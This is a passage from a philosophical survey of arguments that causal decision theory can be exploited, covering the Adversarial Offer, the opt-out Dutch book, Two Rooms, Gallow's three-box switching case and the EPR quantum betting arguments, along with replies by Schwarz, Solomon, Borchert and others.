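| Decided to decline | $0 | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

In every row, and for every other mixture of inclinations, some option looks better than the state he is in. He loses $0.25 on average whenever he ends up with a box and breaks even when he doesn't, so no state is worth more than $0 to him. But at least one box always has a causal value of $0.50 or more. The problem therefore has no equilibrium. Schwarz found the same for Dicing with Death.

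Schwarz gives two possible responses. The first is that declining is better than buying, even though neither decision is stable. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. If declining can be the better choice under CDT, the buyer keeps his dollar and the objection no longer applies.

It isn't clear how CDT can accept this judgment, because the causal formula never ranks declining first. The judgment must have another basis, and the obvious one is the second column of the table, where declining is worth $0 and every state that leads to a purchase is worth less. But using that column would amount to applying the backup rule considered for Dicing with Death, which relies on the evidentialist's reason here too.

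The second response is that no option is rationally permitted or forbidden. CDT would then not require the buyer to lose money, but it wouldn't require him to keep it either, even though he knows that buyers lose on average and people who decline don't. Schwarz is not sure how bad this would be. If the buyer expects to buy a box, it could make sense for him to pay a smaller sum beforehand to avoid the offer, and Schwarz accepts that consequence.

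If the buyer can't decide, the shop eventually closes and he keeps his dollar. Indecision has no such natural end in Death in Damascus, since a man who can't decide whether to leave the city stays there, and Death may be waiting. But a causal decision theorist can't recommend hesitating until closing time. If the buyer foresees that he will hesitate that long, he should think that the seller predicted it and filled both boxes. By his own rule, he should then stop hesitating and buy one.

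An evidentialist's refusal is also odd, because once he has decided to decline, he too thinks that both boxes are probably full, and he still buys neither. He can answer that if he bought one, it would probably turn out to be empty. A causalist will reply, as she does about Newcomb's problem, that taking a box doesn't empty it. Each can complain that the other ignores something, but only the causalist buys a box and so loses money on average.

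### Later replies

Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the buyer is risk-neutral, so a causalist might hope that some risk aversion would protect him. Solomon (2025) makes this reply to Spencer and Wells in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability rather than by the probability itself. A risk-averse agent might, for example, square the probability.

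Take someone in the Frustrater who thinks that the predictor foresaw the envelope with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.25. Either box gives her a 0.75 chance of at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of $100. Its value is then:

$50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25

The envelope is worth $40, so she takes it. If she deliberates gradually and the predictor is right 90% of the time, she becomes indifferent among all three options but about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. Solomon concludes that the Frustrater only combines two familiar problems, unstable decisions and risk aversion. Causalists can either allow risk aversion or attribute the intuition in favor of the envelope to an irrational fear of risk.

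The same degree of caution helps much less in the Adversarial Offer. A box that holds money with probability P is worth $3 × P² − $1 to the cautious buyer, which is positive when P is above about 0.58. He declines when P is 0.5. But once he has decided to decline, each box holds money with probability 0.875, by the assumptions behind the table above, and is worth about $1.30 to him even after the adjustment for risk. If he adjusts his confidence gradually, he ends up about 95% confident that he will buy a box, and he still loses $0.25 on average with each purchase. A much more cautious buyer would decline more often, but he would also refuse many good bets elsewhere.

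Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, challenges the probabilities in the argument instead. Suppose an opaque box contains colored balls, including exactly three blue ones, and one of the blue balls has a red spot. If someone draws a blue ball, the probability that it has a red spot is one third. But there is no basis for a precise probability that a ball drawn from the box will have a red spot. Borchert thinks a predictor's track record similarly supports a probability for each prediction given what the agent does, but not a precise outright probability. Without precise outright probabilities, she can't calculate causal expected utility, so CDT gives no verdict on the Frustrater. Borchert suggests the point also applies to the Adversarial Offer.

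The buyer could try to derive these probabilities from his confidence about what he will do, as Joyce and Schwarz assume he can. Borchert denies that such confidence should guide a decision, at least in cases like these. Causalists who rely on deliberation to answer Egan therefore can't easily adopt Borchert's reply as well.

The proof also withstands part of the challenge, because it works for all values of *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ that add up to 1, and the buyer doesn't need to know them. So on any precise probabilities that his evidence allows, some box is worth at least $0.50. But it may be B1 on some of them and B2 on others, and then he can't say which box is a good purchase. Whether he should decline depends on his rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities. Borchert's reply also leaves the causalist without a recommendation in Newcomb's problem, because the causal formula needs precise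 probabilities there too. Borchert suggests adding the dominance principle as a separate rule, which restores two-boxing but doesn't settle what to do in the Adversarial Offer, where no option dominates another.

In his defense of CDT, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal raises a different doubt. He sets out conditions a situation must meet to count as a Newcomb problem. One is that nothing the agent learns while deliberating should change her confidence that the prediction is right, given what she does. He argues that predictors who exploit ordinary statistical patterns could meet his conditions in Newcomb's problem, but that Newcomb Insurance would need something fantastical, such as a machine that simulates the agent's thoughts.

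The condition on deliberation is also hard to meet in the Adversarial Offer. The buyer has a new reason to change his mind each time he leans towards a box, while a two-boxer has no such reason. Suppose he has gone back and forth five times. A seller who knows only his age and habits may have foreseen where he started but not where he would stop, so he could reasonably think the chance that she predicted his final choice is below 75%. If she does no better than chance, buying a box gains him fifty cents on average. The seller needs a method that still works on people who know about it and are trying to do the opposite of what it predicts.

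## Paying to avoid one's own later choice (2021)

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer regrets his purchase as soon as he makes it, so the seller could offer to take the box back for a small fee. If he agreed, he would have no box and slightly less money, however she had filled the boxes. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer who knew about the return offer might foresee using it, and so might not buy a box. To guarantee a loss, they instead put the extra offer before the sale.

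### Twenty cents on Monday

In the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, on the same terms as before. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict his answer, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday, so he expects to buy a box, though he may not know which. Whichever box he buys, he expects to lose $0.25, the average loss for buyers. Paying on Monday costs only $0.20, so under CDT he should pay.

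| What he does | What he gets |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | −$0.20 for certain |
| Refuses on Monday, buys a box on Tuesday | $2 or −$1, averaging −$0.25 |
| Refuses on both days | $0 for certain |

The causalist loses twenty cents in every possible state, and he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. The seller's predictions need to be right only three times in four. If Monday's choice were the only one, refusing would dominate paying, and no causalist would pay. Refusing doesn't dominate here because he expects that if he refuses, he will later make a purchase that will probably cost him a dollar.

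In most Dutch books the victim accepts at least two deals. This buyer accepts one, and the other costs him money only because he foresees it and pays to avoid it. The seller would prefer him to refuse the Monday deal, since she makes $0.25 on average when he buys a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the buyer doesn't have to follow CDT on Monday. If he followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, he would still pay to avoid Tuesday's choice, because anyone who knew his habits would expect him to lose an average of $0.25 on it. Paying is sensible given that forecast, so any mistake lies in the purchase he expects he would otherwise make on Tuesday.

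The replies to the Adversarial Offer therefore apply here too. Schwarz doesn't think CDT recommends buying a box, so he also denies that following its advice guarantees a loss. He accepts that someone who expects to buy one anyway, "stupidly", should pay the twenty cents. But a causalist who would buy whichever box looked better when time ran out can't use Schwarz's reply, since he expects to buy a box by following his own rule.

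### Two Rooms

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* describes a similar case, called Two Rooms, that has no seller. An agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35. In Room 2 she faces the Frustrater, who offers her an envelope with $40 and two boxes that together hold $100. Solomon also calls the case Two Doors.

A causalist knows that in Room 2 she would take one of the boxes, because CDT always ranks at least one of them above the envelope. She also knows that the box would probably be empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she can expect $7.50 from Room 2, so she enters Room 1 and takes the $35. She could have had $40 for certain by entering Room 2 and taking the envelope.

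She has passed up $5 and lost nothing she already had. Spencer is less interested in the money than in the dispute over CDT, which he thinks has stalled because each side trusts its own intuitions about cases. He therefore argues from a principle about preferences. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent prefers a decision in which she knows some option would pay $40 to one in which she knows every option would pay $35. A decision in which every option pays $40 is clearly better than one in which every option pays $35. Adding options can't make the better decision worse for a rational agent, because she can ignore them. A causalist who prefers Room 1 violates the principle.

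The principle covers only perfectly rational agents. Spencer imagines having a brain lesion that would make him pick one of the worst options. He would then have good reason to avoid a room that contained a terrible option, even if it also contained a very good one. He thinks the causalist is right to avoid Room 2 for a similar reason, and that her mistake is being disposed to take a box once she is there. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise blame the buyer's plans for Tuesday rather than his payment on Monday.

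A causalist might question whether extra options are always harmless. In Schwarz's analysis of Newcomb Insurance, an agent does worse if she can choose a whole plan at once, because the predictor takes her extra control into account. But this doesn't help the causalist much in Two Rooms, since the envelope in Room 2 holds $40 whatever the Frustrater predicted.

Solomon argues that a risk-averse causalist can satisfy the principle. If she expects to take the envelope in Room 2, the room is worth $40 to her and she enters it. However, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, his own calculation makes her only about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. The other 15% of the time she takes a box, which is empty nine times in ten, so she has about a 13% chance of getting nothing. If she squares probabilities, as his agent does, entering Room 2 is worth about:

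$40 × 0.87² ≈ $30

She would still choose the $35. Solomon's defense works if she is sure she will take the envelope, but then the boxes look better to her, even allowing for the risk.

### Betting on survival and selling the bet back

The buyer and the agent outside the two rooms both have to foresee a later choice. In Demski (2019), *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the agent loses money because she values the same outcome differently just before and just after she acts.

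A causal decision theorist faces Death in Damascus, and Death always predicts her choice correctly. When she chooses a city, she may also buy a ticket for 1 unit of value that pays 3 if she survives. She thinks she is equally likely to choose either city, so by the causal rule she has an even chance of surviving in each. The ticket is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 to her, and she buys it. Right after she acts, before she learns anything else, a bookmaker offers her 0.5 for a promise to pay him 3 if she survives. She now knows which city she has chosen and is sure that Death will be there, so she accepts.

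| | She survives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket | +2 | −1 |
| The later deal | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Both together | −0.5 | −0.5 |

She buys the ticket even if she foresees the later deal. The bookmaker will offer her the deal, and she will accept it, whether or not she has a ticket, so she still values the ticket at 0.5. An evidentialist refuses the ticket and accepts the deal, which gains her 0.5 if she dies, and she is certain she will.

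The scheme resembles Psycho-Insurance, in which the agent also bets against the predictor while deciding and then bets on him. Pressing the button was itself the bet against him there, but Demski's bets are separate from the choice of city, so a bookmaker could add similar ones to other decisions. In a more general version from October 2020, the agent first buys a ticket that pays if she does a certain act and the act turns out worse than the causal rule predicts. Before deciding, she prices the ticket by what the act is evidence of. While deciding, she prices it by the causal rule, so it looks worthless and she sells it back for less than she paid.

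The general version works only if the agent thinks, right up to the moment of choice, that she might do the act. The less likely she thinks it is, the less money the bookmaker can take from her, and he can take nothing if she already knows she won't do it. Demski concludes only that an act's causal and evidential expectations should agree. This could mean giving up CDT or correcting how it works out what an act would bring about. He is also unsure how much weight a Dutch book should carry, since causal and evidential decision theory are both inconsistent over time, though he thinks only CDT is open to this one.

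### Sixty dollars for the next box

A causalist can question all three arguments by asking whether the agent could ever have settled on the choice that costs her money. The case of the three boxes, in which an agent may pay $60 to swap the box she has picked for the next one, is harder to answer in this way. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, sets it out with a predictor who is right 80% of the time and whose errors fall evenly on the other two boxes. Schwarz calls the problem Utility Cycle with Switching. The boxes hold these amounts, with −$100 standing for a bill:

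| | He predicted she would end up with A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Suppose the agent has picked A, and let *x* be her probability that she will keep it. She can no longer end up with C, so there is only a 0.1 chance that he predicted C. The chance that he predicted B is 0.8 − 0.7 × *x*, and the chance that he predicted A is 0.1 + 0.7 × *x*. The causal values are:

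Keep A: −$100 × (0.8 − 0.7 × *x*) + $100 × 0.1 = $70 × *x* − $70

Pay for B: $100 × (0.1 + 0.7 × *x*) − $100 × 0.1 − $60 = $70 × *x* − $60

Paying is $10 better whatever *x* is, and by symmetry the same is true if she picked B or C. So she pays, and on average she ends up $60 poorer. One time in ten the new box holds $100 and she comes out $40 ahead, so her loss isn't certain with this predictor, though it would be with an infallible one. In either case her plan is dominated, because picking the same box at the start and keeping it would have left her with $60 more in every state.

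The decision to pay is stable, since swapping still looks better once she has decided to swap. It therefore doesn't matter whether CDT uses her probabilities from before or after deliberation. Gallow's argument needs only the weak principle that if one of two options would look better whichever she chose, she should choose that one. He accepts this principle himself, although he rejects the orthodox theory.

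The agent can also lose the $60 without picking a box first. By the same reasoning, when only two boxes are available, she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. In Gallow's Pay or A, she will be offered box A first unless she pays $60. If she refuses A, she will be offered a choice between B and C. She knows that she would choose C, so at the start she is in effect choosing between A and C, and she takes A. If she pays, she will be offered B first and, if she refuses it, a choice between A and C. She knows that she would choose A, so she is in effect choosing between B and A, and she takes B. She values B at $70 more than A, so she pays the $60, even though she could have had B for free by refusing A and then choosing B.

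Gallow thinks a causalist can defend these preferences, even though their circularity looks irrational in itself. When all three boxes are available, C gives her a reason to prefer A to B that she doesn't have otherwise, since A is better than C and C is better than B. So choosing between two of the boxes is a different problem from choosing among all three. He admits that she still loses the $60.

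Schwarz, who finds the case more troubling than the opt-out, concludes that if the predictor can foresee the agent's first pick, she has no stable state at that stage, even indecision. But his payoffs there seem to be mistaken, because they count what is in the box she picks first instead of what is in the box she swaps it for. With the swap included, an evenly undecided agent expects to lose $60, and each of the three boxes is also worth −$60 to her, so she has no reason to stop being undecided. Schwarz isn't worried that planning and acting lead to different choices here, because he thinks she begins with an irrational choice. He can't explain the difference that way if her first pick comes from a stable state of indecision.

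### A quarrel between her selves?

Gallow's main answer is that an agent who makes a series of choices is like a group of people who can't coordinate. In a tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by grazing another animal on shared land, and together they ruin it, though none of them has chosen irrationally. Gallow suggests that the successive stages of a person's life can ruin her in the same way if her earlier self can't bind her later one. He adds that evidentialists lose money in other sequences of choices. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes another such sequence.

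Philosophers have given similar replies to other Dutch books. Two people who disagree about a horse race can each make a reasonable bet with the same bookmaker and together be certain to lose money. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, attributes to David Christensen the view that a Dutch book spread over time is more like a disagreement between equally competent people than like a Dutch book at a single moment. Miller thinks that both kinds of Dutch book, and such disagreements too, arise only from the same sort of uncorrected fault, so there is no principled reason to excuse the kind spread over time. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects all arguments that infer what it is rational to believe or prefer from how an agent would behave over time. This would rule out the argument from the opt-out case. But as Oesterheld and Conitzer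 note, some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility are themselves Dutch books, and it would be odd to rely on those while ignoring the ones that count against CDT.

Schwarz agrees that a tragedy of the commons needn't involve an irrational choice, but he denies that Gallow's case is such a tragedy. He argues that herders who cared only about the total good of the village would never ruin the land. The agent with the three boxes is like those herders, because at both stages she wants only to end up with as much money as possible.

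A shared goal isn't enough, however, if the selves have different beliefs. Spencer gives an example in Ahmed's Insurance, a variation on Newcomb Insurance. The clear box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $50 or a debt of $50. The agent then bets for or against the predictor on the usual terms. If she takes both boxes and bets "accurate", she loses $15 in either state, and if she takes one box and bets "inaccurate", she gains $25 in either state. Suppose her earlier self thinks the two predictions are equally likely, and she believes throughout that he is right 90% of the time. In each cell below, the earlier self's value for the plan comes before the later self's:

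| | Bet "accurate" | Bet "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Take both boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier self does better taking both boxes whichever bet follows, and the later self does better betting on "accurate" whichever boxes she took. Together they lose $15, although both would have preferred the $25. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though they care about the same winnings. They disagree because the later self knows which boxes she took and the earlier one didn't. Spencer thinks both choices are rational, so he doesn't think exploitation over time is enough to refute CDT.

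But he shows that this defense doesn't work for Two Rooms. Suppose the agent thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the $100. Considered as plans, entering Room 2 and taking a box is worth $50 to both of her selves, entering Room 2 and taking the envelope is worth $40, and entering Room 1 is worth $35. The two selves agree about everything, and both rank Room 1 last.

The same is true of the opt-out case. If the buyer thinks on Monday that the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box, the plan of refusing to pay and then buying a box is worth at least $0.50 to him. Refusing both offers is worth nothing, and paying is worth −$0.20. He would agree with this ranking on Tuesday, yet he pays on Monday because he values the purchase in two ways, at $0.50 or more as part of a plan he might choose and at −$0.25 as something he expects himself to do. Solomon says that CDT generally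 uses conditional probabilities to value a future act and unconditional ones to value an act the agent is choosing now.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version with two actual people. The buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the twenty cents. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow CDT. She pays, because she expects him to buy a box and lose money on average. He would make the same forecast if asked on Monday. So this loss, unlike the one in Ahmed's Insurance, can't be excused by a conflict between selves, because there is no such conflict here.

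Gallow's own case lies between these. Before picking a box, an evenly undecided agent values every plan without a swap at $0 and every plan with a swap at −$60. After picking A and deciding to swap, she values keeping it at −$70 and swapping it at −$60. She has learned that she won't end up with C, so her earlier and later selves do have different information. But Schwarz argues that this information isn't why she wants to swap. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and she must decide whether to swap before she picks a box. If he foresaw a swap, the box she picks holds the bill and the next one is empty. If he foresaw that she would keep her box, it is empty and the next one holds $100. Either way, swapping costs $60 and gets her a box worth $100 more, so she should decide to swap even before she knows which box she will pick.

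### Do causalists get worse boxes?

Schwarz thinks the causalist's loss is more like the two-boxer's smaller winnings in Newcomb's problem. He imagines watching many people play. When the predictor expects an evidentialist to pick A first, he expects her to keep it, so he leaves A empty and puts $100 in B. When the predictor expects a causalist to pick A first, he expects her to swap, so he puts the $100 in A and leaves B empty. By the second stage the causalist is choosing between worse boxes, but Schwarz denies that she brought this on herself, since the predictor filled them before she picked. Schwarz concedes that at the first stage her options are, strictly speaking, no worse than the evidentialist's.

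Gallow says that people who don't swap would earn more in exactly the same environment. This is true of players who end with the same box, while Schwarz is right about players who start with the same box. For example, a causalist might pick A and swap it for B, while an evidentialist picks B and keeps it. If the predictor foresaw both correctly, both players faced boxes with the same contents, and the causalist has $60 less.

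This comparison is more damaging to the causalist than the one between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer could not have done anything to put a million dollars in her box, but the causalist with the three boxes could have picked B at the start and had the same empty box without paying for it. The predictor's arrangement makes A a bad box to be left with, but it doesn't explain why she should have to pay $60 to get B.

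### What happens between Monday and Tuesday

Changing one's mind isn't always a fault. Suppose an agent knows that a predictor will scan her brain tomorrow and that she will then face Newcomb's problem. According to CDT, before the scan she should commit to taking one box, paying to do so if necessary, because the commitment will cause the predictor to put the million in. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial. After the scan, according to CDT, she should take both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a causalist can justify the change, since the scan ends the agent's influence over what is in the box.

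They note that evidentialists change their minds in a similar way when both boxes are transparent. Before looking, an evidentialist would pay to commit herself to taking one box, because the commitment is evidence that the million is there. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she takes both boxes.

In the opt-out case, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't affect what is in the boxes on Monday or Tuesday. Between the two days, he doesn't look inside them or learn anything new about how well she predicts. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that his view changes only because CDT treats a choice differently when the agent is making it. They think this inconsistency is much worse than the one in Newcomb's problem, partly because it leads to a Dutch book.

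A causalist can say that this difference is itself a good reason. On Monday, the buyer is forecasting what he will do, and a good forecast uses everything his behavior is evidence of. He would be foolish to ignore the connection between his purchase and the seller's prediction, just as he would if he were forecasting someone else's purchase. On Tuesday he has to choose, and his choice can't change what is in the boxes, so the causalist thinks it would be a mistake to let that connection guide his choice.

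This explains why he pays on Monday, but it doesn't show that he should buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he expects whichever box he buys to be worth seventy-five cents, and he will expect the same as soon as he has paid for one. Some box looks worth more than a dollar only while he is choosing. He would have reason to trust that estimate if he had better information then than before or after. But he has learned nothing since Monday that favors buying, and he doesn't yet know which box he will buy. Once he knows, he will regret the purchase.

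Oesterheld and Conitzer advise caution about judging a decision theory by cases that involve a series of choices, because philosophers haven't settled what such cases show. They add that a causalist who sets those cases aside still has to answer the Adversarial Offer, which involves only one choice. If a causalist can show that CDT lets the buyer decline on Tuesday, the buyer also has no reason to pay on Monday.

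## How good the predictor must be, and whether one is needed

The seller in the Adversarial Offer only has to predict better than chance and choose the prize to suit her accuracy. This answers an objection a causalist might raise, that nobody could set up the offer because it is hard to predict someone who keeps trying to do the opposite of what one expects. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that the objection would be the most convincing defense of CDT if it were true.

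### The smallest useful advantage

A seller who guesses at random which of the two boxes a buyer will take is right half the time. Suppose she does a little better and is right with probability 1/2 + *e*, whichever box he takes. She charges $1 and puts *X* dollars in each box she expects him not to buy. (In the original offer, *e* was 0.25 and *X* was 3.)

The buyer finds the money only if she was wrong, which has a probability of 1/2 − *e*. Her average profit in dollars is therefore:

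1 − (1/2 − *e*) × *X*

This is positive as long as *X* is below 2/(1 − 2*e*). The buyer, for his part, always gives at least one box an even chance or better of holding the money. Under CDT that box is worth at least *X*/2 − 1 to him after he has paid, which is positive if *X* is above 2. So the offer works for any prize in this range:

$2 < prize < $2/(1 − 2*e*)

The upper limit is above $2 whenever *e* is positive, so any advantage over chance leaves room for a suitable prize. If the seller is right 55% of the time, *e* is 0.05 and the limit is about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, the two sides calculate as follows:

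Seller's average profit: $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055

Causal value of the better box: at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05

The seller earns most when the prize is barely above $2, in which case she averages just under 2*e* dollars per sale:

| Her accuracy | Upper limit on the prize | Most she can average per sale |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.04 | $0.02 |
| 55% | $2.22 | $0.10 |
| 60% | $2.50 | $0.20 |
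| 75% | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $10.00 | $0.80 |

A weak predictor therefore needs many customers who are almost indifferent to risk. At $2.10, the better box may seem worth only five cents more than its price, and a slightly cautious buyer might not buy it. The same accuracy is enough to cause him a sure loss, however. If he expects to lose 5.5 cents on Tuesday, he will pay five cents on Monday to avoid the offer.

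### Predicting people and programs

A causalist would have to be completely unpredictable to be safe from every version of the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that people are, even when being predictable puts them at a disadvantage. They compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, where a player does badly if her opponent can predict her choice, and cite evidence that most players follow patterns an opponent can exploit. One online program predicts a player's next move from her earlier moves and from data on other players. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost, which is about 62% of the rounds that weren't draws. Random guessing would have won about half of those.

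This shows that people are bad at acting randomly, but not that a seller could predict a single purchase. The program has data on many moves by the same player, and people playing for fun have little reason to concentrate.

She also can't rely on a general tendency that her customers know about. Suppose 55% of them take the box on the left, and she always predicts that one. She is right 55% of the time overall, but a buyer who knows her method will take the box on the right and find the money. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024), uses Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem to distinguish overall accuracy from accuracy about each option. Stalnaker thought that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time just by predicting two-boxing. Such a predictor would nearly always be wrong about one-boxers. The money-losing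 cases need a predictor who is reliable whichever option the agent takes.

A causalist can also say that a person whose choices are predictable isn't really following CDT, because following it includes outthinking the seller or acting randomly enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer with a buyer who is a deterministic computer program, which always gives the same output for the same input. A seller who knows the program's source code can predict it perfectly, however it reasons. The causalist would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. They add that someone could in principle predict any deterministic physical agent by copying it atom by atom.

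The physicist Eric Cavalcanti had made a similar point about Newcomb's problem in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), observing that one can predict a program by running another copy with the same inputs. He thinks that a company whose AI programs might face Newcomb's problem should build them to follow EDT. He also considers how a program might avoid being reliably predicted. If it knew the prediction, it could do the opposite, and perhaps it could work out the prediction for itself if it had access to its own algorithm.

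A program with access to its own algorithm may still be unable to predict its choice. If it tried to do so by running a copy of itself, it would never finish, because the copy would have to run another copy first. The seller can run the program without this problem because she is not part of it. She only has to keep the boxes closed until the buyer has paid.

Another objection to the possibility of the case is that the buyer cannot treat his own choice as evidence. Schwarz mentions philosophers who think that a deliberating agent should regard her acts as evidentially independent of the past. If they are right, P(S | A) equals P(S) for anything the seller did yesterday, so an evidentialist values the boxes as a causalist does. The evidentialist would therefore buy one too, and the seller would profit from both buyers.

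### A buyer with a coin

The buyer in the original offer has no coin, but if he had a fair one, he could use it to pick a box and make an average profit of fifty cents. As in Dicing with Death, though, CDT never gives him a reason to prefer the coin. At most it permits him to toss it when the boxes look equally good. A causalist who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and the seller can predict his choice. She can also add a cent to B1, which may remove the tie.

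Some causalists would still toss the coin. The seller can't foresee how it will land, but she may be able to foresee that the buyer will use it, and she could then leave both boxes empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this may put him off buying. Let *r* be his probability that she predicted a toss. His probabilities for finding money in B1 and in B2 now add up to at least 1 − *r*, instead of at least 1. The better box is therefore worth at least:

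$3 × (1 − *r*)/2 − $1

This guarantees a purchase only if *r* is below one third. Above that, he may think that neither box is worth a dollar, in which case he should keep his money according to CDT.

They suggest that she could raise the prize to make up for his suspicion. To be sure of tempting him, she would have to offer more than $2/(1 − *r*). But a seller who is right 75% of the time loses money on prizes above $4, so this works only while *r* is below one half. She would also have to know how suspicious he was.

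Their simplest solution is for the seller to watch the buyer. If he tosses a coin, she empties both boxes, and otherwise she leaves them alone. Tossing the coin and buying a box would then cause him to lose about a dollar, so CDT ranks it below declining. That leaves him with the options in the original offer, so he buys a box without tossing.

This variant is a fair test of CDT's advice, though it may look rigged because the seller now changes the contents in response to what the buyer does. The penalty applies to anyone who tosses, whichever theory he follows, and CDT never required him to toss. It takes away a profitable option, but the buyer knows the rule and can still decline for free.

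This variant is harder to carry out than the original offer, because the seller must both predict the buyer's choice and detect whether he is randomizing. A coin is easy to see, but a buyer could choose by glancing at the second hand of his watch. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who detects the brain activity of someone silently reciting a counting rhyme, and they see no reason to think this is less realistic than predicting a choice. The variant is more plausible if the buyer is a program, because a seller with access to the program can check whether it is using a source of random numbers.

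### Betting against quantum mechanics

Another answer to the impossibility reply is to find losing bets that need no predictor. Ahmed's book contains one, and Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, develop the argument further. They use an experiment in which a source sends one of two entangled particles, whose properties are linked even when far apart, to each of two detectors. Each detector has three settings and shows "yes" or "no". When both have the same setting, their readings always match. When the settings differ, the readings match 25% of the time.

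The agent chooses two different settings and then bets. A bet on "same" pays $2 if the readings match, and a bet on "different" pays $1 if they don't. Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, gives the expected values:

"Same": 0.25 × $2 = $0.50

"Different": 0.75 × $1 = $0.75

Ahmed argues that CDT nevertheless endorses a bet on "same". Suppose a causalist thinks that nothing at one detector affects the other, and concludes that the two readings are statistically independent given everything that could influence them. Readings at the same setting could then always match only if each pair of particles left the source with a shared list of answers, one for each setting. A list has three entries, and each is "yes" or "no", so at least two of them must be the same. Write *s*₁₂ for the probability that the entries for settings 1 and 2 match, and so on for the other pairs. Then:

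*s*₁₂ + *s*₁₃ + *s*₂₃ ≥ 1

A bet on "different" with settings 1 and 2 is worth 1 − *s*₁₂, which is no more than *s*₁₃ + *s*₂₃. A $2 bet on "same" with whichever of the other two pairs is more likely to give "same" is worth at least that sum. This reasoning applies to every pair, so for any bet on "different", some bet on "same" is at least as good.

In the experiment, the three frequencies add up to only 0.75. No collection of lists could produce that sum if the settings were chosen independently of the lists. This is a version of a theorem John Bell proved in 1964.

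A bookmaker could turn this into a loss like the one in the Adversarial Offer by selling only the bet on "same", for $0.60. The causalist calculates that at least one pair of settings has at least a one-in-three chance of matching, so he values a bet on that pair at $0.67 or more. He buys it and loses ten cents on average.

Whether a causalist has to reason this way depends on what she thinks causes the readings to match. Cavalcanti considers four interpretations:

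| Interpretation | How it explains the correlation | Does CDT bet against quantum mechanics? |
|---|---|---|
| Superdeterminism | Earlier causes fix both the chosen settings and the particles' answers | Yes |
| Acausal correlation | The correlation has no cause | Yes, in Cavalcanti's view |
| Nonlocal causation, as in Bohmian mechanics | Events at one detector influence the other | No |
| Retrocausality | The choice of settings influences the particles' earlier state | No |

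Ahmed and Caulton find a conflict on three of the eight hypotheses they consider, and concede that there is none on any version of the Many Worlds interpretation. They also argue that anyone who gives any credence to one of those three hypotheses has strong reasons to reject CDT.

Cavalcanti argues for a similar conclusion with a game in which a player can take $1,000 or try for $1 million. She wins the million if a certain measure of correlation, averaged over many pairs of particles, is above 2.8. Quantum mechanics allows values up to about 2.83, but the measure can't exceed 2 if each pair carries fixed answers that are independent of the measurement settings. A causalist who calculates as though the pairs carried such answers takes the $1,000, although almost everyone who tries for the million wins it.

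If she gives only 1% weight to this way of calculating, her expected value for the measure is still slightly too low, at about 2.82. Cavalcanti says the organizer could then exploit her by moving the winning line above that figure. But a higher line isn't enough, because she would still give herself about a 99% chance of winning, worth $990,000, so she would turn down the $1,000 and play. The organizer would have to offer her more than $990,000 not to play. Any credence in this way of calculating can cost her money, but a small credence costs her only a small share of the prize.

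Causalists reject the calculation itself when the correlation has no cause. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, say that CDT is about what depends on what, and that a dependence can be a matter of law without being causal. Someone who thinks the readings depend on each other in this way shouldn't treat them as independent, but should use the chances that the experiments support and bet on "different". An evidentialist who accepted Ahmed and Caulton's assumptions about chance would bet against the evidence too.

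Schwarz adds that these are the assumptions Bell refuted. Ahmed answers in a footnote that the chances a causalist needs measure causal influence in a single case and need not match long-run frequencies. Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance works like that. Suppose someone has run the experiment with both detectors on setting 3, which guarantees that the readings match, and now offers a bet that pays $1 if they do. Buying the bet doesn't influence the readings, so on Ahmed's view the chance of a match might be one half, and a causalist should refuse to pay $0.90 for a bet that is certain to win.

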